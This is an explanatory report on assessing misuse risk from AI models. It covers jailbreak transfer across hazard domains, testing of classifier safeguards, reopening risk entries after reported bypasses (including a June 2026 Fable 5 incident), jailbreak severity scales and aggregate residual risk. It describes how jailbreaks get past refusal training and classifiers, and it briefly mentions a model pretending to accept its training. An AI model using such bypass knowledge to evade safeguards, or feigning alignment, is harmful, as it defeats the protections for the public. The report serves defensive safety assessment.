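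OpenAI tested whether one jailbreak transfers across tasks within a single domain, cybersecurity. It used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 models, then applied the best one to CyberGym, a set of tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI added further mitigations.

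The jailbreak did not make the model noticeably worse at the tasks, but the rest of the system still stopped most attempts. A single success rate would combine these two results. The final result of zero applies only to that attack, because OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards after seeing it.

### Why a classifier for one domain can stop transfer

A jailbreak reopens an entry only if it gets past every safeguard that protects that entry. If biological requests face a classifier that fraud requests don't, a jailbreak that overcomes refusal training may work for fraud but not for biology.

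In rough outline, OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 uses a fast classifier to detect whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or the combined area of biology and chemistry. If it does, a second model checks whether the answer is too dangerous and can block it. A fraud request that touches neither area would not reach the second model, so an assessor shouldn't credit this system in a fraud entry.

FAR.AI's measurements suggest how much this kind of screening matters. The team sent its harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the service rejected before the model began to answer. Each percentage below is an average across the study's two sets of requests.

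| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, biology was the only domain where the service rejected most requests in advance, and the only one where the cost analysis recorded no universal jailbreak. Partial screening seems to have helped much less. Grok 4.5 rejected 39% of chemical requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest domain to attack for someone who stopped at the first reliable jailbreak.

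The pattern doesn't prove that early screening caused the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected only 1% of chemical requests at that stage and still had no universal chemical jailbreak, so its refusal training or later checks must have stopped the attacks. The percentages also come from plain requests, and a classifier that recognises those may miss disguised ones.

Domain-specific classifiers should also make jailbreaks transfer better from biology to fraud than from fraud to biology. A jailbreak developed against biological safeguards has already bypassed refusal training and a strong classifier, so it has a good chance of working on fraud, while one developed for fraud hasn't been tested against the biological classifier. An assessor who measures transfer from biology to fraud therefore can't assume the same rate in the other direction.

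The separation is weaker when classifiers share components. OpenAI uses one monitor design for both of its protected areas, so a jailbreak that evaded the second model in one area might also work in the other. Even so, the monitor performed differently in each area on OpenAI's difficult test sets. It caught 94.8% of high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of cyber cases, so the share it missed was nearly four times as large in cyber.

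### Running the test on an assessment

Outside organisations test safeguards with their own domains and requests, which may not match the entries in a particular assessment. The assessor can measure transfer directly by running each known bypass on requests from every entry that credits the safeguard and recording the share of entries it reopens.

The test first requires a collection of bypasses. The developer's red team, outside testers and user reports can supply them, but the collection will be incomplete. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. The collection may also be biased towards broad bypasses, because red-teamers often look for universal jailbreaks and may not report narrow ones. This bias would make transfer look more common than it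 is.

Near-duplicate bypasses cause a similar problem. If forty are small variations on one idea, that idea will dominate the average. Timm and colleagues adjust their cost estimates for this by measuring how many components successful attacks have in common. For an internal test, grouping similar bypasses and counting each group once may be enough.

The tester should run each bypass on a version of the system where it still works on the entry it was originally found for. If the developer has already fixed the bypass, it may fail on every entry, and the results would not show whether it used to work on other entries. The tester therefore needs to keep older versions of the safeguards or run the test before the fix goes live.

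The requests for each entry should match what an attacker would need. Individual questions are enough for a harm that takes a single answer, but for a long cyber operation the tester should use complete tasks, as OpenAI did with CyberGym, because a jailbreak that gets one answer may not keep working for hundreds of steps.

The more requests a bypass fails on, the stronger the evidence that it rarely works. If it fails on all ten requests for an entry, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it fails on all 72, the upper limit is about 4%. These limits hold only if the requests are a fair sample of what attackers would ask.

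The tester should also run every request several times without the bypass. Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, and Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 7 of 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. A tester who skipped this step might blame a bypass for answers the model gives anyway, and would miss that an entry with many such answers was never properly closed.

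The assessor should decide before the test what success rate counts as reopening an entry. FAR.AI's 75% threshold suits a study that compares models, but it is too lenient for a harm that needs only one answer, where even a 5% success rate might be too high. Reporting the success rate beside the verdict lets readers apply their own threshold.

The record should also show which safeguard stopped each failed attempt. A test that sends requests and scores the replies covers refusal training and real-time classifiers. It may not cover usage monitoring, so a successful bypass may remove only part of the protection for an entry that also credits monitoring.

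The six-entry assessment from earlier shows how to read the results. Five of its entries credit refusal training directly. Suppose the developer knows of four bypasses, A to D, each found while testing one entry.

| Bypass and where testers found it | Ransomware | Water sabotage | Data theft | Biological | Chemical | Share of the five entries reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ransomware | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 60% |
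| B, data theft | yes | no | yes | no | no | 40% |
| C, chemical | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 80% |
| D, biological | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

To estimate transfer, the assessor excludes the entry where testers found each bypass, because success there is guaranteed. Of the remaining 16 combinations, 10 reopened an entry, so the average transfer rate is 63%.

The 63% average is a poor estimate for almost every entry. Bypasses found on other entries reopened ransomware and data theft every time, water sabotage three times out of four, chemical weapons once out of three, and biological weapons never. Using 63% for every pair would overstate how often a bypass reopens the biological entry and understate it for ransomware.

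The sixth entry, impersonation fraud, doesn't credit refusal training, but the reviewer found earlier that the monitoring team looks only at accounts with many refusals. The tester should run the four bypasses on fraud requests too and check whether the accounts sending them still come up for review.

Four bypasses are too few to support firm conclusions. None of the three that came from other entries worked on the biological entry, but that would happen one time in eight even if the true transfer rate were 50%.

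## Reopening entries after a bypass is reported

A developer that has run transfer tests knows roughly how widely its known bypasses work across hazard entries. When someone reports a new bypass, the developer still has to limit the harm while it finds out which entries to reopen.

### From the report to a closed entry

The developer first identifies the safeguard that failed. Suppose an outside researcher reports a jailbreak that gets the model in the six-entry assessment to write ransomware. Refusal training failed, because the model complied. If the service also runs a cyber classifier, the developer should be able to tell from the logs whether the request reached it. The developer then needs to retrain the classifier if it let the request through, or fix the software that routes requests if the classifier never received it.

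The developer then uses the safeguard table to retrieve every entry that credits the failed safeguard. All six do, including the fraud entry, which depends on refusal training only indirectly.

All six entries are now marked open until somebody has tested them. "Open" means only that the evidence for closing the entry no longer holds, and the service can keep running. If entries instead stayed closed until somebody showed that the bypass worked there, an entry that nobody tested would stay closed for good. A developer with a set of test requests ready for each entry can quickly try a new bypass on all of them and close the unaffected ones again. Without that preparation, its entries could always be open, since expert testers find jailbreaks in nearly every model.

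Next, the developer sets interim limits while it prepares the repair. It can restrict the affected capability to vetted users, send risky requests to a weaker model, or tighten a classifier. Anthropic, for example, says it can adjust the safety margin of its cyber classifiers. Widening that margin is a natural first response because it needs no new system, but it doesn't help with entries outside the classifiers' scope, such as fraud.

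Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But the fix may be narrow. A classifier trained on the reported prompts may miss reworded versions, so the retest should include both the original bypass and variations on it. The retest should also cover every open entry, using the version of the system that customers will use. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards could also be used to check that the repair hasn't weakened something else. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* describes the standard as a baseline of attacks that a leading model should withstand, and a model that fails it can be broken with publicly documented techniques.

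Finally, the developer closes each entry that passes, and records the new evidence and a new credit. Restoring the old figure is often a mistake. Suppose the assessment had claimed a 5% chance per year that anyone would defeat the safeguard, and somebody defeated it three days after release. If the claim were right and the risk were spread evenly over the year, the chance of a defeat within three days would be about one in 2,400. Attackers probably try hardest just after a release, which makes the early failure less surprising, but the 5% still looks too low.

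### What 18 open days cost

In the twenty-entry assessment, each entry has one attempt a year, and every attempt succeeds if the safeguard is gone. If a bypass opens all twenty entries for 18 days, the expected harm in that time is

20 × 18 / 365 = 0.99 units.

The assessment's figure for the whole year was 1.0 unit. The other 347 days add 0.95 units at the normal rate, so the year's total is 1.94, nearly double that figure.

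The safeguard's risk achievement worth is a faster way to get the same answer. Its value is 20, so a day without the safeguard carries as much risk as 20 days with it, and about 18 days without it (365 / 20) carry as much risk as a full year with it. If each entry had its own safeguard, with a risk achievement worth of 1.95, a developer could lose one of them for 187 days before accumulating that much risk.

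The next table varies the assumptions. Each figure covers the same 18 days, and entries with a working safeguard stay at 5%.

| What happens during the 18 days | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| All twenty entries stay open | 0.99 |
| The bypass works on only five entries | 0.28 |
| All twenty stay open and attempts triple after the bypass becomes public | 2.96 |
| A full repair arrives after nine days | 0.52 |
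| An interim limit stops 80% of attempts from the end of the first day | 0.24 |

A crude limit applied on the first day works better than a complete repair on the ninth day, even though the limit lets through four times as many attempts as the original safeguard did. Preparing interim limits in advance is therefore worthwhile for most developers.

It is easy to understate how many days the entries were exposed. Exposure starts when attackers could first have used the bypass, which may be the day of release, but the developer's own records probably start with the report. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity. The entries remain exposed while the company confirms it.

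### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The 18 days in the example match a real case, in which US export controls on two Anthropic models lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026. Anthropic took the models offline for that period, so the harm was lost use rather than exposure to misuse.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

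According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about its report on Thursday night. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. The letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

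The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios notes that many of the company's foreign-born employees needed access for their work.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

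Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but was approved first, most likely because Anthropic knew who Mythos 5's users were, though neither side has said so. If access controls that can separate groups of users are in place before an emergency, a developer has options besides switching everything off. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied with the order and kept the model available to US citizens.

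Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers one known technique, but a hazard entry needs a failure probability for everything attackers might try, so an assessor shouldn't enter it as a 1% failure probability.

The repair also made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic plans to reduce these false positives over time. Each reduction lets through some requests that the tested version blocked, so an entry closed because of the July classifier needs a new test whenever Anthropic loosens it.

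### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models and gave access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

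Unnamed people gave Axios the government's account. Sources familiar with Amazon's report said the jailbreak gave access to parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. An administration official said other companies' models weren't regarded as such threats because they didn't reach the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated.

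Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and defenders need AI models to answer such questions to keep up with attackers.

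The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the vulnerabilities in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have gotten the model to do. If a prompt gets past a safeguard on an easy task, a cautious official may reasonably worry about harder ones, especially when the model behind the safeguard is unusually capable. Testing the technique on requests from every cyber entry would have addressed that worry directly. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This supports Anthropic's reading, although both this account and the comparisons with other models come from Anthropic.

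The finding would affect very few entries in a hazard log. Anthropic's published categories class the discovery of vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk dual use, outside the eighteen prohibited and high-risk groups. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A reviewer would therefore have been right to reopen that entry until tests showed whether the technique could produce anything more dangerous. Nothing in either account suggests that the technique worked for ransomware or sabotage, let alone for biological weapons.

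The Amazon finding was therefore not a universal jailbreak, and at the end of June Anthropic said that nobody had discovered one for Fable 5. The whole product went offline because the order covered the whole model and Anthropic couldn't apply it to only some users. The case is evidence that a developer can lose an entire product over a bypass that reopens one entry or none. It is weaker evidence that one bypass reopens every entry, though critics of shared credit could cite it for that.

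### How severity scales score breadth

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common way to rate jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum followed in November 2026 with its own draft. A rating helps a developer decide how quickly to act, but the developer can't use either draft to determine which entries to reopen, because both rate breadth only within cybersecurity.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times worse than the last. The scorer adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools (capability gain), how many distinct offensive tasks it works on (breadth), how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and one that works on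 many targets or types of attack scores higher. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Kumari's *Explained* describes as a way to rank successful cyber jailbreaks, has four similar parts, each scored from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works, without specific redesign, across at least two entirely unrelated categories of cyber operation, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but had no confirmation that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped to write it.

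0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities, measures breadth across subjects instead. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD).

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, BM is the share of tested models it affects, and FD is the average quality of the output. RT, for retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, and is zero if nobody can adapt the jailbreak to another subject. The five standard tests cover methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent, anthrax and the reproduction of text from a Harry Potter book. 0DIN has announced seven further scoring attributes for categories of harm it had missed.

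| Scale | What the breadth score counts | When it is zero | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Targets, tasks and attack types | The technique works on one vulnerability | Cyber only |
| Frontier Model Forum's draft | Actions and categories of cyber operation | It works on one action or target and can't be adapted | Cyber only |
| 0DIN's score | Share of tested subjects | It can't be adapted to other subjects | Drugs, chemical and biological weapons, copyright; no cyber among the five standard tests |

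The cyber scales don't measure whether a bypass also reopens entries outside cyber. In the transfer test, bypass A reopened the three cyber entries, and bypass D reopened the same three plus both weapons entries. On either cyber scale, A and D would probably get the same score for breadth. Anthropic lets scorers raise the final level when the rubric seems to underestimate the risk, so a careful scorer could rate D higher. But scoring would stop at CJS-0 for a jailbreak that offered nothing new in cyber, even if it reopened the biological entry.

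The Forum's top score for scope, a three, also covers a wide range of jailbreaks. It applies both to a jailbreak that works on two unrelated kinds of cyber misuse and to one that works on all nine of Anthropic's prohibited uses, though a developer would have to reopen far more entries for the second.

0DIN's score counts other subjects, but it rates a jailbreak across the whole industry. A jailbreak that works on all the test subjects, but on only one model out of ten and one vendor out of five, scores 6.05 if its output quality is 80%. A second jailbreak with the same quality that works on every model from every vendor, but for only one subject, scores 6.4. The second may well matter more to the public, but for the developer whose model the first one broke, the first would reopen every entry in the test and the second only one.

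A developer can use any of these scores to decide how quickly to respond, as long as it also records each entry as reopened, not reopened or untested. Untested entries stay open regardless of the score.

Both cyber scales also measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can fall even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have rated as severe, but the same discovery rates zero today because every scanner detects it. Comparing against current tools is sensible for judging how much harm one output adds, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the ratings of jailbreaks on another company's model, if scorers count what attackers can get from the weaker service.

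A moving baseline affects the inherent risk in a hazard log. If free tools can already do what the jailbroken model can do, the assessor can lower that risk. This doesn't change the credit for the safeguard, because the bypass still works and might produce something more harmful when the developer releases a stronger model behind the same classifier.

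## Deciding whether the overall residual risk is acceptable

A developer can close every entry in its hazard log and still release a model whose total risk nobody has judged. In the twenty-entry assessment, the assessor found 0.05 units of harm a year acceptable for one entry and closed all twenty on that basis. The total of 1.0 unit a year doesn't appear in any entry, so somebody has to add up the entries and decide separately whether to accept the total.

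### Why the total needs its own limit

A limit on each entry limits the total only if the number of entries is fixed. If each entry is allowed 0.05 units, twenty entries can add up to 1.0 unit and two hundred to 10.

The assessor can also change the verdict by splitting an entry. Suppose a ransomware entry has a residual risk of 0.20, which exceeds the limit for a single entry. If the assessor splits it into attacks on hospitals, schools, banks and town councils, at 0.05 each, all four pass, although attackers would do just as much harm. A limit on the total residual risk prevents this, because the four entries still add up to 0.20.

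Limiting only the total risk isn't enough either. An assessment with one entry at 0.90 units and nineteen at 0.005 has a total just under 1.0, but one group of victims bears nearly all of the risk.

Ratings in words make the total risk harder to judge because twenty "low" ratings can't be added together. If "unlikely" is defined as a yearly chance of 1% to 10%, then twenty unlikely incidents add up to between 0.2 and 2 expected incidents a year. An assessor who prefers words can keep them but has to state the range each one represents.

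### What the rules ask

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers risk management for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Paragraph 5, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires that the "residual risk associated with each hazard, as well as the overall residual risk" be "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't set an acceptable level or a method for working out the overall risk. Paragraph 8 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, which is a good reason to set the acceptable level before the results come in. The interactions mentioned in paragraph 4 are between the Act's own requirements, so a reviewer shouldn't cite that paragraph as a rule about shared safeguards.

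Medical device manufacturers have made the same two judgements for years. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the third edition of the international standard ISO 14971, requires a manufacturer to define in its risk management plan how it will evaluate the overall residual risk and the criteria for accepting it. These criteria can differ from those for individual risks. They must be objective, but the manufacturer sets the level. A chart of probability against severity can help, but van Vroonhoven (2022) emphasises in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that the chart isn't itself the criteria.

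*Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains that the extra step is needed because several small risks can combine into an unexpectedly big one. Its example is a single control measure meant to control two independent risks at once, which is the shared-safeguard problem with two entries, though the article doesn't work through it. The article is on the website of BSI, the British standards body, but gives its authors' views and not an official position.

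Under the third edition, the manufacturer weighs the total residual risk against the benefits of using the device. This comparison is reasonable for a scanner, because the patient bears the risk but also gets the benefit, and can read about the remaining risks first. It is weaker for AI misuse, because if somebody uses a model to sabotage a town's water supply, the residents suffer whether or not they used the model. A developer that justifies a high total by its benefits should state who receives them and who bears the risk.

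For the most capable general-purpose models, the closest equivalent is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers "systemic risks", or large-scale harms from such models. Under Measure 4.1, a developer that signs the code defines tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on the model's capabilities, and justifies how it will use them to decide whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin that allows for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable.

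Tiers are as hard to add together as verbal ratings. A model could be one tier below the limit for biological weapons and one tier below the limit for cyberattacks, and Measure 4.1 has no rule for combining the two, so each developer has to devise and defend its own. The code also calls for scenarios within each systemic risk. A typical risk entry corresponds to one scenario, so the assessor has to combine risks twice, first within each systemic risk and then across them. The same safeguard may appear at both stages.

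Only some of these duties apply today. The AI Act dates below come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal note on the amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Text | Who it concerns | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
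| AI Act, Article 9 | AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Chapter V | Providers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Code of practice | Developers that choose to sign it | Available now as a way to demonstrate compliance with Chapter V |
| ISO 14971 | Medical device manufacturers that follow it | Current edition published in December 2019 |

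The postponed dates are fixed, and The Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension. Even if a company signs and follows the code, that isn't conclusive evidence that it complies with the Act.

### What a second safeguard is worth

Suppose that before testing, the developer of the twenty-entry model set an overall limit of 0.5 units a year. The total residual risk of 1.0 is twice that limit, so it is not acceptable without changes.

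The most obvious remedy is another safeguard on every entry. Say that the existing safeguard is refusal training, which fails in 5% of attempts, and that the developer adds a classifier with a failure probability of 10% per attempt. If the classifier fails independently of the refusal training, the total is

20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1 units a year.

If the classifier fails half the time when refusal training has failed, the total is

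20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5 units a year.

The first result is far below the limit, and the second only just meets it.

A test of the classifier alone would show a 10% miss rate in both cases. In the overlapping case, it misses 50% of the attempts that beat refusal training and about 7.9% of the rest, which averages 10%. The developer therefore has to measure how often the classifier misses attempts that have got past refusal training. This takes many attempts, because only one in twenty gets that far. A thousand attempts would leave about fifty for the classifier. If it missed 25 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on such attempts would be about 36% to 64%, which would put the total between about 0.36 and 0.64 units.

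A weaker safeguard can reduce total risk more than a stronger one if it fails for different reasons than the safeguard already in place. One that independently misses 30% of attempts would bring the total down to 0.3 units, compared with 0.5 for the overlapping classifier, even though the classifier misses only a third as many attempts on its own.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai draw a similar lesson about techniques meant to keep AI systems themselves from causing harm. They consider ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They also compare seven real or proposed techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques are training on human feedback, training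 on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions, including a model that only pretends to accept its training, threaten all three. Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly, is also fairly cheap but avoids three of those five.

The comparison is theoretical and exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring, so it can't be used to estimate how much refusal training and classifiers overlap. But Dung and Mai trace the overlap to a common training process, and misuse safeguards can overlap for the same reason. If the developer trains a classifier from the same base model and on the same examples used for refusal training, the classifier is easy to add but may well miss the same disguised requests.

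Process engineers would also look for common parts, like the single motor starter behind the four compressor shutoffs. Suppose refusal training and the classifier have the same 5% and 10% failure rates, but both depend on a component that fails in 2% of attempts, and are otherwise independent. The common component contributes 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 units, and the total is about 0.45. A better classifier would reduce the total only slightly, since most of the remaining risk comes from the component.

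### Protecting the gravest entries and restricting access

The developer can also spend its effort on a few entries. So far every success has done one unit of harm. Suppose instead that two of the twenty entries would do ten units each. The total with refusal training alone is then

0.05 × (2 × 10 + 18 × 1) = 1.9 units a year.

A separate safeguard that covers only those two entries, and fails independently 10% of the time, removes 0.9 units, compared with 0.09 if it covered two ordinary entries. A narrow safeguard is also more likely to be independent, as the tests of domain-specific screening suggested, although the developer must still check for common parts.

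Restrictions reduce the number of attempts rather than the share that succeed. Suppose the developer limits the capabilities behind ten of the original entries to vetted users, which removes 80% of the attempts in those entries. The expected number of attempts falls from 20 a year to 10 + 10 × 0.2 = 12. The table compares this restriction with the classifier, for entries of equal harm.

| Choice | Total a year | Yearly rate if one bypass defeats refusal training and any classifier |
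|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 1.0 | 20 |
| Add a classifier that fails independently | 0.1 | 20 |
| Add a classifier that fails half the time when refusal training has failed | 0.5 | 20 |
| Restrict ten entries | 0.6 | 12 |
| Restrict ten entries and add the overlapping classifier | 0.3 | 12 |

An independent classifier gives the lowest total risk, but only the restrictions limit the damage from a bypass that gets past every other safeguard. The restrictions also have the most visible drawback, because honest users lose access. The equivalent for a medical device is to exclude vulnerable patients from its intended use. According to BSI, a manufacturer that can't reduce the total risk by adding controls, changing the device or restricting its use must abandon development. The EU code also lists keeping a model off the market, withdrawing it and recalling it among the options.

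The last choice is to accept a total above the limit and give reasons. This amounts to raising the limit, and the developer should record it as such. The fact that every entry passed is not a reason to do this, but benefits can be, subject to the caveat about who receives them.

Attackers may be able to get the same help from a competitor's model, which would lower the harm that one release adds. But this argument needs care, because if two companies each release an equally dangerous model, each can point to the other and record almost no added risk, although the public would be safer with neither model.

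### Why a layer that fails can still be worth having

Expert testers have broken nearly every safeguard they have tried. The usual argument for still giving these safeguards some credit is that breaking one takes an attacker time and money. Many people who would spend an afternoon on a harmful project would not spend six months on it. FAR.AI's tests showed how much the time and money required vary between models.

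Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turn this reply into a calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, with evidence for each step. The team, which includes AISI staff, wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm.

The test starts with a set of harmful requests that specialists consider representative of what an attacker would need. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many answers each person has obtained after each hour of effort. Account bans would interrupt the test, so the system only notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team determines the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks.

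The developer then converts time into risk:

risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the harm from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. Safeguards change p(t) because attackers need more time to reach any given chance of success. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had released it.

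With invented numbers, the method works like this. Five novices a year begin an attempt. Each needs 100 answers, which take ten weeks to collect and use if the assistant refuses nothing, and anyone who gets that far has a 20% chance of success. If 30% of novices would persist for ten weeks, the risk is

5 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.30 successes a year.

Now suppose that getting past the safeguards adds fifteen weeks, and that only 3% of novices would persist for 25. The risk falls to

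5 × 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.03 successes a year.

The safeguards have cut the risk tenfold, even though a patient attacker can still beat them every time.

The reply is sound only as long as each attacker has to spend the fifteen weeks. If one person publishes a jailbreak that anyone can copy in a minute, the risk returns to 0.30. To guard against this, Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer keeps red-teaming after release, pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. It also promises to bring risk back under control within a month of a warning sign, by restricting access if necessary.

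To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly removes all protection. With their example settings, the yearly risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which is probably optimistic if it makes the news. A month would be far too slow for a harm that takes only a few days, and they leave that case unresolved.

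### One safety case covers one harm

The example covers one class of harm, through one route, by novices with less than $30,000. It includes the claim, based on expert judgement of capability tests, that this route is the only way the assistant could push that class of risk over the limit. The example would be roughly one risk entry in a hazard log. It doesn't cover the same harm caused by a well-funded group, or a different harm whose prevention depends on the same safeguards.

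Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such a case would be harder to write if there were many routes to harm, because no set of requests could easily represent them all. They suggest testing a task that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as writing malware that closely resembles ordinary software. If red-teamers can't get help with even that, they probably can't get help with the harder tasks in the same category. This inference seems reasonable within cyber misuse when one classifier covers the whole category. It wouldn't support a conclusion about fraud, because the classifier may not run on fraud requests at all.

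A developer could write a separate safety case for each of twenty entries, but the total risk could be unacceptable even if every case is sound. Suppose each entry normally carries 0.01 units a year, and a universal jailbreak raises every entry's yearly rate by 0.01 each month. If the limit per entry is 0.04, each case correctly shows that the developer has three months to respond. But the combined rate starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.20 a month. If the overall limit is 0.40, the developer has only one month. Someone therefore has to simulate the jailbreak across all the entries at once.

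The method also depends on numbers that are hard to get. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that overly cautious assumptions can "cry wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily. The method's main advantage over a rating such as "low" is that a reviewer can see each assumption and change it.

### An acceptance statement for the twenty entries

Measure 7.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a good outline for an acceptance statement. It calls for a detailed justification that includes the safety margin, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how the developer made the decision, including any influence from outside evaluators.

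The model statement below is for the version with ten restricted entries and an overlapping classifier. All its facts are invented.

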